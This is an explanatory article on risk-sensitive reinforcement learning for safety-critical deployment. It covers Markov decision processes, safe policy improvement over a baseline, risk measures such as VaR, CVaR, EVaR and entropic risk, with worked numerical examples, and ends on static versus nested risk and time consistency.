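# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes for deploying learned policies in safety-critical applications

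## Markov decision processes, returns and baseline policies

Reinforcement learning studies how a program that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty can learn from experience which actions bring high reward. Its usual goal is the highest average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning and operations research, instead gives extra weight to bad outcomes. This is closer to what someone running a fleet of vehicles or an intensive care ward wants, because a rare disaster in those settings can matter more than a good average.

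Both are based on the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces the first MDP formulations to Richard Bellman in the 1950s and the first risk-sensitive version to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson.

### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system that moves in steps. At each step, the system is in a *state* $s$, and a decision-maker, called the *agent*, takes an *action* $a$. The system then moves to a new state $s'$ with *transition probability* $P(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that can be negative.

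*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates such a process with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is the robot's battery level, either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

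In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a condition on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A vehicle's position alone is not enough, because where it will be in a second also depends on its speed. Brake temperature and ice on the road can matter too. Engineers cannot include every relevant variable, and those they omit can cause errors in any calculation that uses the model.

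A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects from some step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *horizon* is the number of steps until the episode ends. For a single trip, the horizon is finite and $\gamma$ can be 1. For a power plant that runs indefinitely, the undiscounted sum could be infinite. Discounting keeps it finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Discounting has a drawback in safety work, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ an accident fifty steps away enters the sum at about half a percent of its size.

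The return is random. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, a tutorial by Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), illustrates this with a histogram of the returns from many runs of one policy from the same starting state. The mean of that histogram is the expected return, also called the *value* of the state under the policy, $v_\pi(s) = E_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only this mean. A risk measure is a different summary of the same histogram that reflects the low returns.

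### The Bellman equation

Computing a value by listing every possible run is hopeless, because the number of runs grows exponentially with their length. The Bellman equation gets round this. It starts from a simple fact about returns, that the return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Now take the expected value of both sides. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however strongly the terms depend on one another, so the two parts separate. The first part is the expected next reward. For the second, average over the states that could come next. Once the system has reached $s'$, the expected return from there is just $v_\pi(s')$, because by the Markov property it makes no difference how the system got there. Written out in full:

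$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

where $r(s,a,s')$ is the expected reward for that move. This is one linear equation per state, and for $\gamma$ below 1 the system has exactly one solution. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, replace the average over actions with a maximum:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\big]$$

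Any policy that takes a maximizing action in every state is optimal.

Sutton and Barto leave the can-collecting robot's probabilities as symbols, but numbers show how its optimal policy depends on them. Suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, a search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.7, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If a search on a low battery avoids running flat with probability 0.8, recharging is slightly better than searching on a low battery, with a value of 14.17 against 14.04. If that probability rises to 0.9, searching becomes better, at 15.98 against 15.36. The optimal robot then searches every time its battery is low and is stranded on one such search in ten, because on average the occasional rescue reduces its return by less than the cans it would miss by recharging.

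The best policy in this example uses only the battery level. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the general theorem for the infinite-horizon discounted case. Under mild technical conditions, which hold automatically when there are finitely many states and actions, some policy that uses only the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. This is because the rewards already collected are a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to every option does not change which option has the highest expectation. By the Markov property, the history has no other bearing on what comes next. The argument also works with a finite horizon if the state includes the number of steps left. However, it depends on the objective being an expectation. Someone who mainly wants to avoid finishing with a total below zero may also need to know how much reward has already been collected.

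*Finite Markov Decision Processes* lists three assumptions behind solving the equation exactly that rarely hold in practice: the transition probabilities are known accurately, there is enough computing power, and the states are Markov. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about $10^{20}$ states, so an exact solution would take thousands of years of computing. Reinforcement learning methods instead learn approximate solutions from sampled experience. When lives or expensive equipment are at stake, the assumption that the transition probabilities are known accurately is usually the most troublesome.

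### Two roads

An operator with a working system usually already has a policy in use, called the *baseline policy*. A *candidate policy* is one that a learning algorithm has produced and that someone proposes to deploy instead. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) describes the usual situation, in which a company or hospital has a batch of data from its current strategy, and the manager will not normally let an untested policy replace that strategy without some guarantee of how the two compare. The baseline need not be especially good, but it has a track record. Much of the theory assumes that the baseline is safe, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) states this assumption openly.

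A very small MDP can show the difficulty. A vehicle at a junction must take one of two roads to its destination. The episode ends after this one decision, so the return is a single reward and the discount factor has no effect. The baseline policy always takes the old road, where the vehicle usually arrives on time but occasionally arrives too late to be of use. The candidate policy always takes the new road, which is faster but occasionally leads to a serious accident.

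| Policy | Usual return | Bad return | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (old road) | 10, with probability 0.8 | 0, with probability 0.2 | 8 |
| Candidate (new road) | 12, with probability 0.95 | −40, with probability 0.05 | 9.4 |

The candidate's mean is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 40 = 11.4 − 2 = 9.4. By the Bellman equation, the new road is the optimal action.

### Chance variation and model uncertainty

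The operator cannot know how the next trip on the new road will go, for two separate reasons. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor, Pineau and Tamar, distinguishes them with two thought experiments. In the first, we run the same policy several times on a single MDP, and the returns differ because the transitions and rewards are random (*chance variation*). In the second, we draw several MDPs from the range of models that the data leaves plausible, run the same policy many times on each, and compare the average returns. The averages differ because we don't know which MDP is the real one (*model uncertainty*).

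More data reduces model uncertainty but not chance variation. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) illustrates this with a coin. After many flips, an observer has a good estimate of the coin's bias, but the next flip is still as random as before.

On the new road, one trip in twenty ends at −40. This chance variation remains even for an operator who knows the probabilities exactly. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether "one in twenty" is correct. If the true accident probability is $p$, the candidate's expected return is $12 - 52p$, which falls to the baseline's 8 when $p$ reaches 1/13, or about 7.7%. Even judged only by expected return, the case for the candidate therefore depends on distinguishing 5% from 7.7%, which takes more than a handful of trips. If the true probability is 5%, a run of twenty trips has a 36% chance of containing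 no accident, in which case every observed return is 12.

In longer problems small errors of this kind build up. Petrik and colleagues consider an operator who estimates the transition probabilities from data and then solves the estimated MDP as if it were the real one. Suppose that for every state and action the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $e$, adding up the absolute differences. The resulting policy can then fall short of the true optimum by as much as

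$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, e$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $e$ at just 0.01, that comes to 1.8 times $R_{\max}$. This is a worst case, and many policies will do much better. But nothing in the calculation guarantees that the new policy even matches the baseline.

### Logged data and trials in the field

The operator has a log, which *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines as a set of trajectories, each labeled with the policy that generated it. A trajectory records the states, actions and rewards of an episode in order.

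Such a log is most informative about the baseline itself. Petrik and colleagues argue that an operator may well have enough data to estimate the transitions that follow the baseline's own actions, but less so for actions the baseline rarely takes. If a vehicle has always taken the old road, its log contains no data about the new one. If drivers had taken the new road once in fifty trips, a log of a thousand trips would include about twenty on it, with an expected one accident among them. The problem also occurs in real experiments. In *Back on Track* (2026), the policy that generated the data was nearly deterministic and rarely returned to the same state, so the data had little variation from which to infer better actions. One standard algorithm for learning from logs produced a policy close to a copy of the old one.

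Trying the new road would show how safe it is, but would probably cause accidents along the way. A rough calculation with a one-sided 95% confidence bound suggests that it would take at least 180 trips to tell an accident probability of 5% from the break-even 7.7%, and about nine of those trips would end in an accident, with a return of −40. Thomas and colleagues think that the lack of guarantees is a major reason reinforcement learning isn't used in applications where a bad policy would be costly or dangerous. Learning purely from logs avoids the danger, but as the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it also rules out the interaction that usually reveals a policy's true value. Once the policy starts to gather new data, it is again controlling a live system and has to meet the safety requirements for live control.

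The FAA, the American aviation regulator, takes a similar position. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. It also calls for separate assurance methods for "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, and "learning" systems, which keep adapting. Learning systems may adapt in ways that worsen their performance and weaken their original safety profile, according to a passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

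Caution also has drawbacks. If the estimates are right, every trip on the old road gives up 1.4 in expected return. A frozen policy can also become outdated. Thomas and colleagues note that any prediction from past data assumes the future will resemble the past, and that advertisers often retrain their policies daily because this assumption fails. A hospital or an airline can hardly do the same with an untested policy, so it needs a rule for when to switch. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) states the common rule, which is to adopt a new policy only if one can certify, with high probability, that it outperforms the baseline.

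Thomas and colleagues and Petrik and colleagues both measure performance by expected return, so a policy counts as "safe" if its average is high enough. Suppose the operator in the two-road example learns every probability exactly. With no model uncertainty, the candidate is certain to pass the test. Over a thousand trips, its expected total return is 9,400, compared with 8,000 for the baseline. But it is also expected to have about fifty accidents at −40 each, while no trip on the old road ends below zero.

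Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz observe that most people prefer a guaranteed 50 to a 5% chance of 1,000, even though both have the same mean. The operator deciding whether to put the candidate policy on the road faces a harder choice, because the riskier option has the better average.

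## Measuring the risk of a return

A risk measure turns the distribution of returns into one number that reflects the bad outcomes. The mean gives those outcomes too little weight, and the worst possible return is too conservative. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give the example of a self-driving car. Avoiding crashes on average would not satisfy a passenger, but a car whose only goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. Most measures in use fall between these extremes, and which of two policies counts as safer can depend on the measure. Below, $X$ is the return of one episode, and a higher number is better for every measure except the probability of an error and the variance.

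### Error states

Sometimes there is one kind of event that an operator wants to avoid. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a policy as the probability that it ever enters an *error state*, such as a collision or an exploded reactor, where the episode ends. If $\Phi$ is the set of error states, the risk from state $s$ is

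$$\rho^\pi(s) = P_\pi(S_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t \mid S_0 = s)$$

The user sets a threshold $\omega$, and the goal is the highest expected return among policies whose risk is at most $\omega$. To compute the risk, the method assigns a cost of 1 when an error happens and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode is either 1 or 0, so the expected total cost equals the probability of an error. This expected cost obeys an ordinary Bellman equation.

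A large negative reward for errors would teach a policy to avoid them, but the operator would not know how likely an error still was. Geibel and Wysotzki also think it inappropriate to measure an explosion that may kill people on the same scale as a chemical plant's yield.

Their experiments show how much this kind of risk can differ from variability of the return. In a small grid world, a policy that reached the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that reached the goals. In another task, a controller set the outflow of a tank with random inflow. The reward was highest at an outflow of 0.8, and an error occurred if the tank level left its permitted range. A policy that always chose 0.8 earned the best possible return with zero variance, regardless of the tank level. An earlier algorithm that measured risk by the variability of the return learned this policy at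 every risk setting.

Geibel and Wysotzki instead maximized $\xi$ times the value, minus the risk, and raised $\xi$ from zero until the risk reached the threshold. With a 10% limit on errors, their controller's squared deviation from the target outflow was 0.02, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. Part of the gain came from reacting to the tank level. When they restricted the controller to a schedule fixed in advance, its deviation rose to 0.062.

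Suppose an accident is the only error state in the two-road example. The baseline's risk is then 0 and the candidate's is 0.05. A threshold of 0.01 rules out the candidate, while a threshold of 0.05 allows it, and it is then chosen for its higher mean. But if arriving too late to be of use also counts as an error, the baseline's risk is 0.2 and it becomes the riskier option. The result depends on which states someone lists as errors, and every listed error counts the same. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider limits of this type, called *chance constraints*, suitable for yes-or-no events like collisions but not for outcomes that range from bad to much worse.

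### Variance

A simple way to put risk into the objective itself, which Harry Markowitz advocated for investment in 1952, is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$E[X] - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(X)$$

The baseline's variance is 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16, and the candidate's is 0.95 × 2.6² + 0.05 × 49.4² = 128.44. The baseline scores higher when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0125.

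Variance counts unexpectedly high returns as risk, an objection Prashanth and Fu (2022) raise for investors in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*. Penalizing variance can therefore lead to absurd choices. A vehicle that stays in the garage has a certain return of 0, so its score is also 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the old road scores 8 − 16 = −8, so staying in the garage scores higher, even though the old road never returns less than 0 and usually returns 10.

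Variance is a better measure of risk when returns follow a normal distribution. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proved that if losses are normal and the required mean is binding, minimizing the variance picks the same portfolio as minimizing either of the two tail measures described next. Returns on the new road are far from normal. An accident happens once in twenty trips, but its return is 4.4 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal distribution would produce a return that low less than once in 100,000 trips.

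### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, write it for rewards as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup\{z : P(X < z) \le \alpha\}$$

The value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the highest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the old road's VaR is 0, because its return falls below any threshold above 0 at least 20% of the time. The new road's return falls below 12 only 5% of the time, so its VaR is 12, which makes it look far better than the old road. Its VaR would still be 12 if an accident gave a return of −40,000 instead of −40, because every accident is in the worst 10% of outcomes, which VaR ignores. VaR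 can also jump when $\alpha$ changes. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.04 drops the new road's VaR from 12 to −40.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. On the old road, the worst tenth of trips are all late arrivals, so CVaR at 0.1 is 0. On the new road, the worst tenth is half accidents and half ordinary trips, so CVaR is (−40 + 12)/2 = −14. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that CVaR is not always the average of the outcomes beyond VaR, because the boundary may split a group of equal outcomes, as it does here. Averaging all returns at or below the VaR of 12 would give 9.4, the ordinary mean, and averaging only those below it would give −40.

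Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that does not require knowing VaR first. They wrote it for losses, with a confidence level equal to $1-\alpha$. For returns it becomes a maximization over a threshold $z$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_z \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[(z - X)^+\big] \Big\}$$

where $(y)^+$ is $y$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Raising $z$ by a small amount gains that amount, but costs $P(X<z)/\alpha$ times as much in shortfall. The gain is larger while $P(X<z)$ is below $\alpha$ and smaller once it is above, so the maximum is at the VaR. On the new road, a threshold of 0 gives 0 − 10 × 0.05 × 40 = −20. A threshold of 12 gives 12 − 10 × 0.05 × 52 = −14, and a threshold of 13 gives −23.

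Rockafellar and Uryasev's formulation made CVaR much easier to optimize. In their portfolio problem, one can search for the best portfolio and the best threshold at the same time. With sampled scenarios, the search becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The solution also gives the portfolio's VaR.

### Caution about chance and robustness to a wrong model

CVaR has another formula, which looks quite different. Suppose outcome $i$ has return $x_i$ and probability $q_i$. Hau and colleagues give CVaR as the lowest expected return after a limited change of the probabilities:

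$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\xi} \sum_i \xi_i x_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \xi_i = 1,\ \ 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{q_i}{\alpha}$$

The new weights $\xi_i$ are probabilities, but each can be at most $1/\alpha$ times the original. The minimum comes from giving the worst outcome as much weight as allowed, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor is 10, so an accident's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 goes to ordinary trips, and the result is again −14.

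Now suppose the operator cares only about the average return but suspects that any probability in the model could be too low by a factor of up to ten. The worst average over all the models this allows is the same minimum, −14. So the CVaR of a policy under one model equals its worst expected return over a set of models, and a smaller $\alpha$ corresponds to a larger set.

Chance variation and model uncertainty are still distinct, and an operator can apply a risk measure to model uncertainty alone. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities as random, computes a policy's expected return for each possible model, and applies a risk measure to those expected returns. Taking the worst case gives a *robust MDP*, which assumes the worst transition probabilities in a given set. If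 the accident probability could be 2%, 5% or 8%, the new road's expected returns are 10.96, 9.4 and 7.84. The robust value is 7.84, just below the baseline's 8. Each figure is an average over many trips, so the loss of 40 from a single accident does not appear separately.

Reweighting also leaves any outcome with probability zero at zero, because it only multiplies probabilities. An operator who saw no accident in twenty trial trips might estimate the accident probability as zero. The new road's CVaR would then be 12 at every $\alpha$.

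### Entropic risk and entropic value at risk

Entropic risk has no boundary between bad outcomes and the rest. It weights every outcome by an exponential function of its return:

$$\rho_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big]$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the expected value averages $e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.30, for an ordinary trip on the new road and $e^{4}$, or about 54.6, for an accident. Accidents therefore account for 2.73 of the total of 3.02, although they make up 5% of trips. The new road's entropic risk is about −11.04, and the old road's is about 7.05.

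Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that, for small $\beta$, entropic risk is approximately the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. At $\beta = 0.1$, this approximation gives 7.2 for the old road, which is close, but 2.98 for the new road, which is 14 too high. The exponential also accounts for the distribution's skewness. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) states that only the mean matters as $\beta$ goes to 0, and only the worst possible return matters as $\beta$ grows without bound.

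Entropic risk also has a reweighting form. Here the weights have no cap, but moving away from the original probabilities carries a price, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\rho_\beta(X) = \min_\xi \Big\{ \sum_i \xi_i x_i + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\xi \| q) \Big\}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\xi\|q) = \sum_i \xi_i \log\frac{\xi_i}{q_i}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ on the new road, the minimum is reached by raising the accident probability to 90.5%. The expected return under those weights is −35.07, and the penalty term adds back 24.03.

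*Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) replaces the price with a fixed limit on the divergence. Hau and colleagues give two equivalent formulas:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\beta>0} \Big\{ -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \frac{E[e^{-\beta X}]}{\alpha} \Big\} = \min_\xi \Big\{ \sum_i \xi_i x_i : \mathrm{KL}(\xi\|q) \le -\log\alpha \Big\}$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit is about 2.30. On the old road, this allows all the weight to go on late arrivals, so the EVaR is 0. On the new road, it allows an accident probability of up to 88.5%, compared with up to 50% for CVaR, so the EVaR is about −34.

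EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level. If no probability grows by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$, the divergence is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, so EVaR takes its minimum over a larger set. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) uses this to certify limits on CVaR, since any policy that meets a limit on EVaR also meets the same limit on CVaR. The certificate may reject policies that meet the CVaR limit.

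| Measure | Baseline (old road) | Candidate (new road) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 9.4 | Candidate |
| Variance (lower is better) | 16 | 128.44 | Baseline |
| VaR at 0.1 | 0 | 12 | Candidate |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 0 | −14 | Baseline |
| EVaR at 0.1 | 0 | −34.0 | Baseline |
| Entropic risk at $\beta$ = 0.1 | 7.05 | −11.04 | Baseline |

### Coherence

One way to choose among measures is to decide in advance how a sensible one must behave. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for financial risk and called a measure *coherent* if it has all of them. For returns, they are:

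- Monotonicity: if $X \ge Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$. A policy that never does worse cannot be riskier.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$. A guaranteed bonus of $c$ raises the measure by exactly $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda\rho(X)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. A change of units changes nothing else.
- Superadditivity: $\rho(X + Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$. Combining two activities creates no extra risk. For costs, the inequality points the other way and the property is called subadditivity.

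The mean, the worst case, CVaR and EVaR have all four properties of a coherent risk measure. The mean minus a multiple of the variance lacks monotonicity, so it can favor leaving a vehicle in the garage even when driving would give at least as high a return in every outcome.

VaR is not superadditive, so a fleet's VaR can be lower than the sum of its vehicles' VaRs. Suppose three vehicles take the new road independently, each with a VaR of 12 at level 0.1, for a total of 36. The chance that at least one has an accident is 14%, which exceeds the 10% level, so the fleet's VaR is 12 + 12 − 40 = −16. An operator who approved the vehicles one at a time would have missed this. The three separate CVaRs add up to −42, while the fleet's CVaR is −19.8, so in this case adding the separate CVaRs overstates the fleet's risk.

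Entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity, so the effect of $\beta$ depends on the units of the return. If the operator recorded returns in units ten times as large, with 1.2 in place of 12, and kept $\beta$ at 0.1, the new road would score 0.86 and the old road 0.79, and the recommendation would flip. Entropic risk can also fail superadditivity. If two vehicles travel the new road in convoy and always crash together, their joint entropic risk at the original scale is about −50, much worse than twice −11.04. This may not be a defect, because two simultaneous accidents may be more than twice as bad as one, for instance if there is only one rescue team. Entropic risk does have a weaker property, concavity, which means that a weighted average of two returns never scores below the same weighted average of their scores. Researchers usually measure costs instead of returns, and call such measures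 *convex*.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use only risk measures with these four properties and two more: two tasks with the same distribution of costs must be equally risky, and there must be no credit for diversification when two costs always rise and fall together. CVaR satisfies all six. They warn that robots using other measures could behave very unsafely, and they cite banking, where the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines for market risk. They assume that all costs are in money, because they interpret risk as the deposit an owner would need to cover a robot's possible costs. Geibel and Wysotzki reject putting all costs on one scale when lives are at stake. For someone who agrees with them, coherence is a good test of how to handle repair bills and delays, but not a way to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

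### Optimized certainty equivalents

Several of these measures belong to one family. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz build their survey around the *optimized certainty equivalent*, introduced by Ben-Tal and Teboulle in 2007:

$$S_u(X) = \sup_\eta \big\{ \eta + E[u(X - \eta)] \big\}$$

A decision-maker with an uncertain income $X$ takes a fixed amount $\eta$ out of it now and values the rest with a concave utility function $u$, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. The present value of the income is the largest possible sum, over all choices of $\eta$, of the amount taken now and the expected utility of the rest.

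Different utility functions give different measures. The function $u(t) = (1 - e^{-\beta t})/\beta$ gives entropic risk, and $u(t) = t/\alpha$ for losses and 0 for gains gives the threshold formula for CVaR. Setting $u(t) = t - t^2/2$ up to $t = 1$ and 1/2 beyond gives the mean minus half the variance, if the return never exceeds its mean by more than 1. The old road violates this condition because its return of 10 is 2 above its mean of 8. Its mean minus half its variance is 0, no better than staying in the garage, while its optimized certainty equivalent is 2. The flat part of the utility function stops good outcomes from counting as risk, which restores monotonicity.

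Every member of the family is monotone and translation invariant, and never exceeds the mean. VaR is not a member, because the new road's VaR of 12 is above its mean of 9.4. EVaR is not a member either, although its formula is a supremum over shifted entropic risks. Each member can also be written as a minimum, over reweighted probabilities, of the expected return plus a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. The link between risk and robustness therefore holds for the whole family. For CVaR, the penalty is zero within the cap and infinite beyond it.

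### Choosing a measure and its level

Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR is statistically more stable than CVaR and can perform better on new data when the extreme tail is poorly modeled, because VaR ignores that part of the distribution. But they also warn that it permits large uncontrolled risks, such as financial options with a tiny chance of an enormous loss. A learned policy is in some ways closer to the options example, because an optimizer rewarded for a high VaR gains nothing by making the worst outcomes less bad.

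CVaR depends on the worst outcomes only through their average. At level 0.1, the new road has a CVaR of −14 whether it carries a 5% chance of −40 or a 0.83% chance of −300. Entropic risk at $\beta = 0.1$ is −11 in the first case and −252 in the second. This sensitivity is useful to someone who fears the larger disaster most, but it makes the whole figure depend on one rare event whose size and probability are hard to estimate.

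The choice of level matters as much as the choice of measure. On the two roads, CVaR is higher for the candidate when $\alpha$ is above 0.3 and for the baseline when it is below. Entropic risk switches from favoring the candidate to favoring the baseline at a $\beta$ of about 0.018, while VaR favors the baseline only when $\alpha$ is below 0.05. According to Rockafellar and Uryasev, people usually take the worst 10%, 5% or 1%. The baseline has the higher CVaR at all three levels, but these levels are conventions from finance and have no special justification for a vehicle or a ventilator.

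A smaller $\alpha$ makes CVaR a more cautious objective. *Varying Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits*, by Anderson, Xu and Zhang, studies how optimizing CVaR approaches optimizing the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks. A smaller $\alpha$ also makes CVaR harder to estimate from data. For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a bound in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) on the variance of the CVaR estimate grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100.

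The risk level $\alpha$ can be set from a tolerable failure rate or from the possible error in the model, rather than by habit. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) applies a guarantee from CVaR to walking robots. If the CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at least $c$, the return falls below $c$ with probability at most $\alpha$. An operator can therefore set $\alpha$ to the highest probability of a return below $c$ that they would tolerate. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) relates $\alpha$ to model error instead. Choosing $\alpha$ for EVaR is equivalent to choosing a KL radius of $-\ln\alpha$, so an operator can set it by judging how wrong the model could be. The paper's own method measures that error with the Wasserstein distance, which, unlike KL divergence, also allows for outcomes that the model left out.

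To choose $\beta$ for entropic risk, one can ask the operator what guaranteed return they would accept in place of a trip on the new road. An answer of 7.85 implies a $\beta$ of about 0.018. Few people could answer this reliably. Prashanth and Fu point out that a limit on the variance may be easier to understand than $\beta$, and that one can calculate $\beta$ from that limit.

None of these methods determines who should answer the questions. Geibel and Wysotzki leave the threshold to the user. Majumdar and Pavone imagine a government agency that certifies robots and chooses the measure according to its own attitude to risk, and they think regulators could conceivably require officially approved measures one day. There is a good case for keeping the decision away from whoever trains the policy, because a developer free to pick $\alpha$ after seeing the returns could get the new road approved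 by choosing 0.35 for CVaR or 0.1 for VaR. The people who would be hurt in an accident also have a stronger claim to be consulted than those who gain from a faster trip. At a minimum, someone should fix the measure, its level and the units before anyone knows which policy those choices favor.

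## Risk of the whole episode and risk at each step

A trip in the two-road example involves a single decision, so there is only one return to measure. In a longer episode, the agent learns something after every step and then chooses again, and a risk measure $\rho$ can enter in two ways. *Static risk* applies it once, to the return of the whole episode. *Nested risk*, which many papers call "dynamic" or "recursive", applies it afresh at every step to the value of what follows. For an episode with three rewards, the two are

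$$\text{static: } \rho(R_1 + R_2 + R_3) \qquad\qquad \text{nested: } \rho\big(R_1 + \rho(R_2 + \rho(R_3))\big)$$

where each inner $\rho$ uses the probabilities that hold given what the agent has seen by then. If $\rho$ is the expected value, the two are always equal, which is why the Bellman equation works. With CVaR they can differ, and they can recommend different policies.

### A coin and a gamble

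The agent moves to state L or state G with equal probability. In L, it receives a reward of 0. In G, it chooses between a certain reward of 10 and a gamble that gives 5 or 22 with equal probability. The operator evaluates policies by CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$, the average return over the worst three quarters of outcomes.

Before the toss, the worst three quarters of episodes are the half that end in L and a quarter that end in G. If the plan is to take the sure 10, static CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 3.33. If the plan is to gamble, the quarter from G are the episodes that pay 5, and static CVaR is 1.67. The operator therefore plans to take the sure 10.

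Suppose the coin then leads to G, and the operator applies the same CVaR to what remains. The worst three quarters of the gamble's outcomes now include all the 5s and half of the 22s, so its CVaR is (0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 22)/0.75 = 10.67. This is more than 10, so the operator abandons the plan, even though it already covered this result of the coin toss.

The two calculations disagree because, seen from the start, only the worse half of what happens in G belongs to the worst three quarters of all episodes. To stay with the plan, the operator must lower the level in G to 0.5, where the gamble is worth only 5. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that, in general, the level at a later step is the original $\alpha$ times the reweighting factors of all the transitions so far. Here static CVaR lowers the probability of G from 1/2 to 1/3, a factor of 2/3,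 so the level becomes 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. The level can also rise. In a two-stage problem in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent that starts with $\alpha = 0.1$ must use $\alpha = 1$ at its second decision to follow its own plan, so it decides by the mean alone.

Nested CVaR keeps the level at 0.75 throughout. The value of G is 10.67 with the gamble and 10 without it. Applying CVaR again to the coin toss gives 3.56 with the gamble and 3.33 without it, so the agent plans to gamble and still chooses to when it reaches G.

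| Choice in G | Static CVaR before the toss | CVaR once in G | Nested CVaR before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 10 | 3.33 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Gamble | 1.67 | 10.67 | 3.56 |

### Time consistency

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem *time-consistent* if the original solution remains optimal when someone solves it again at a later stage, after seeing some of the random outcomes. The coin problem with static CVaR at a fixed level is not time-consistent.

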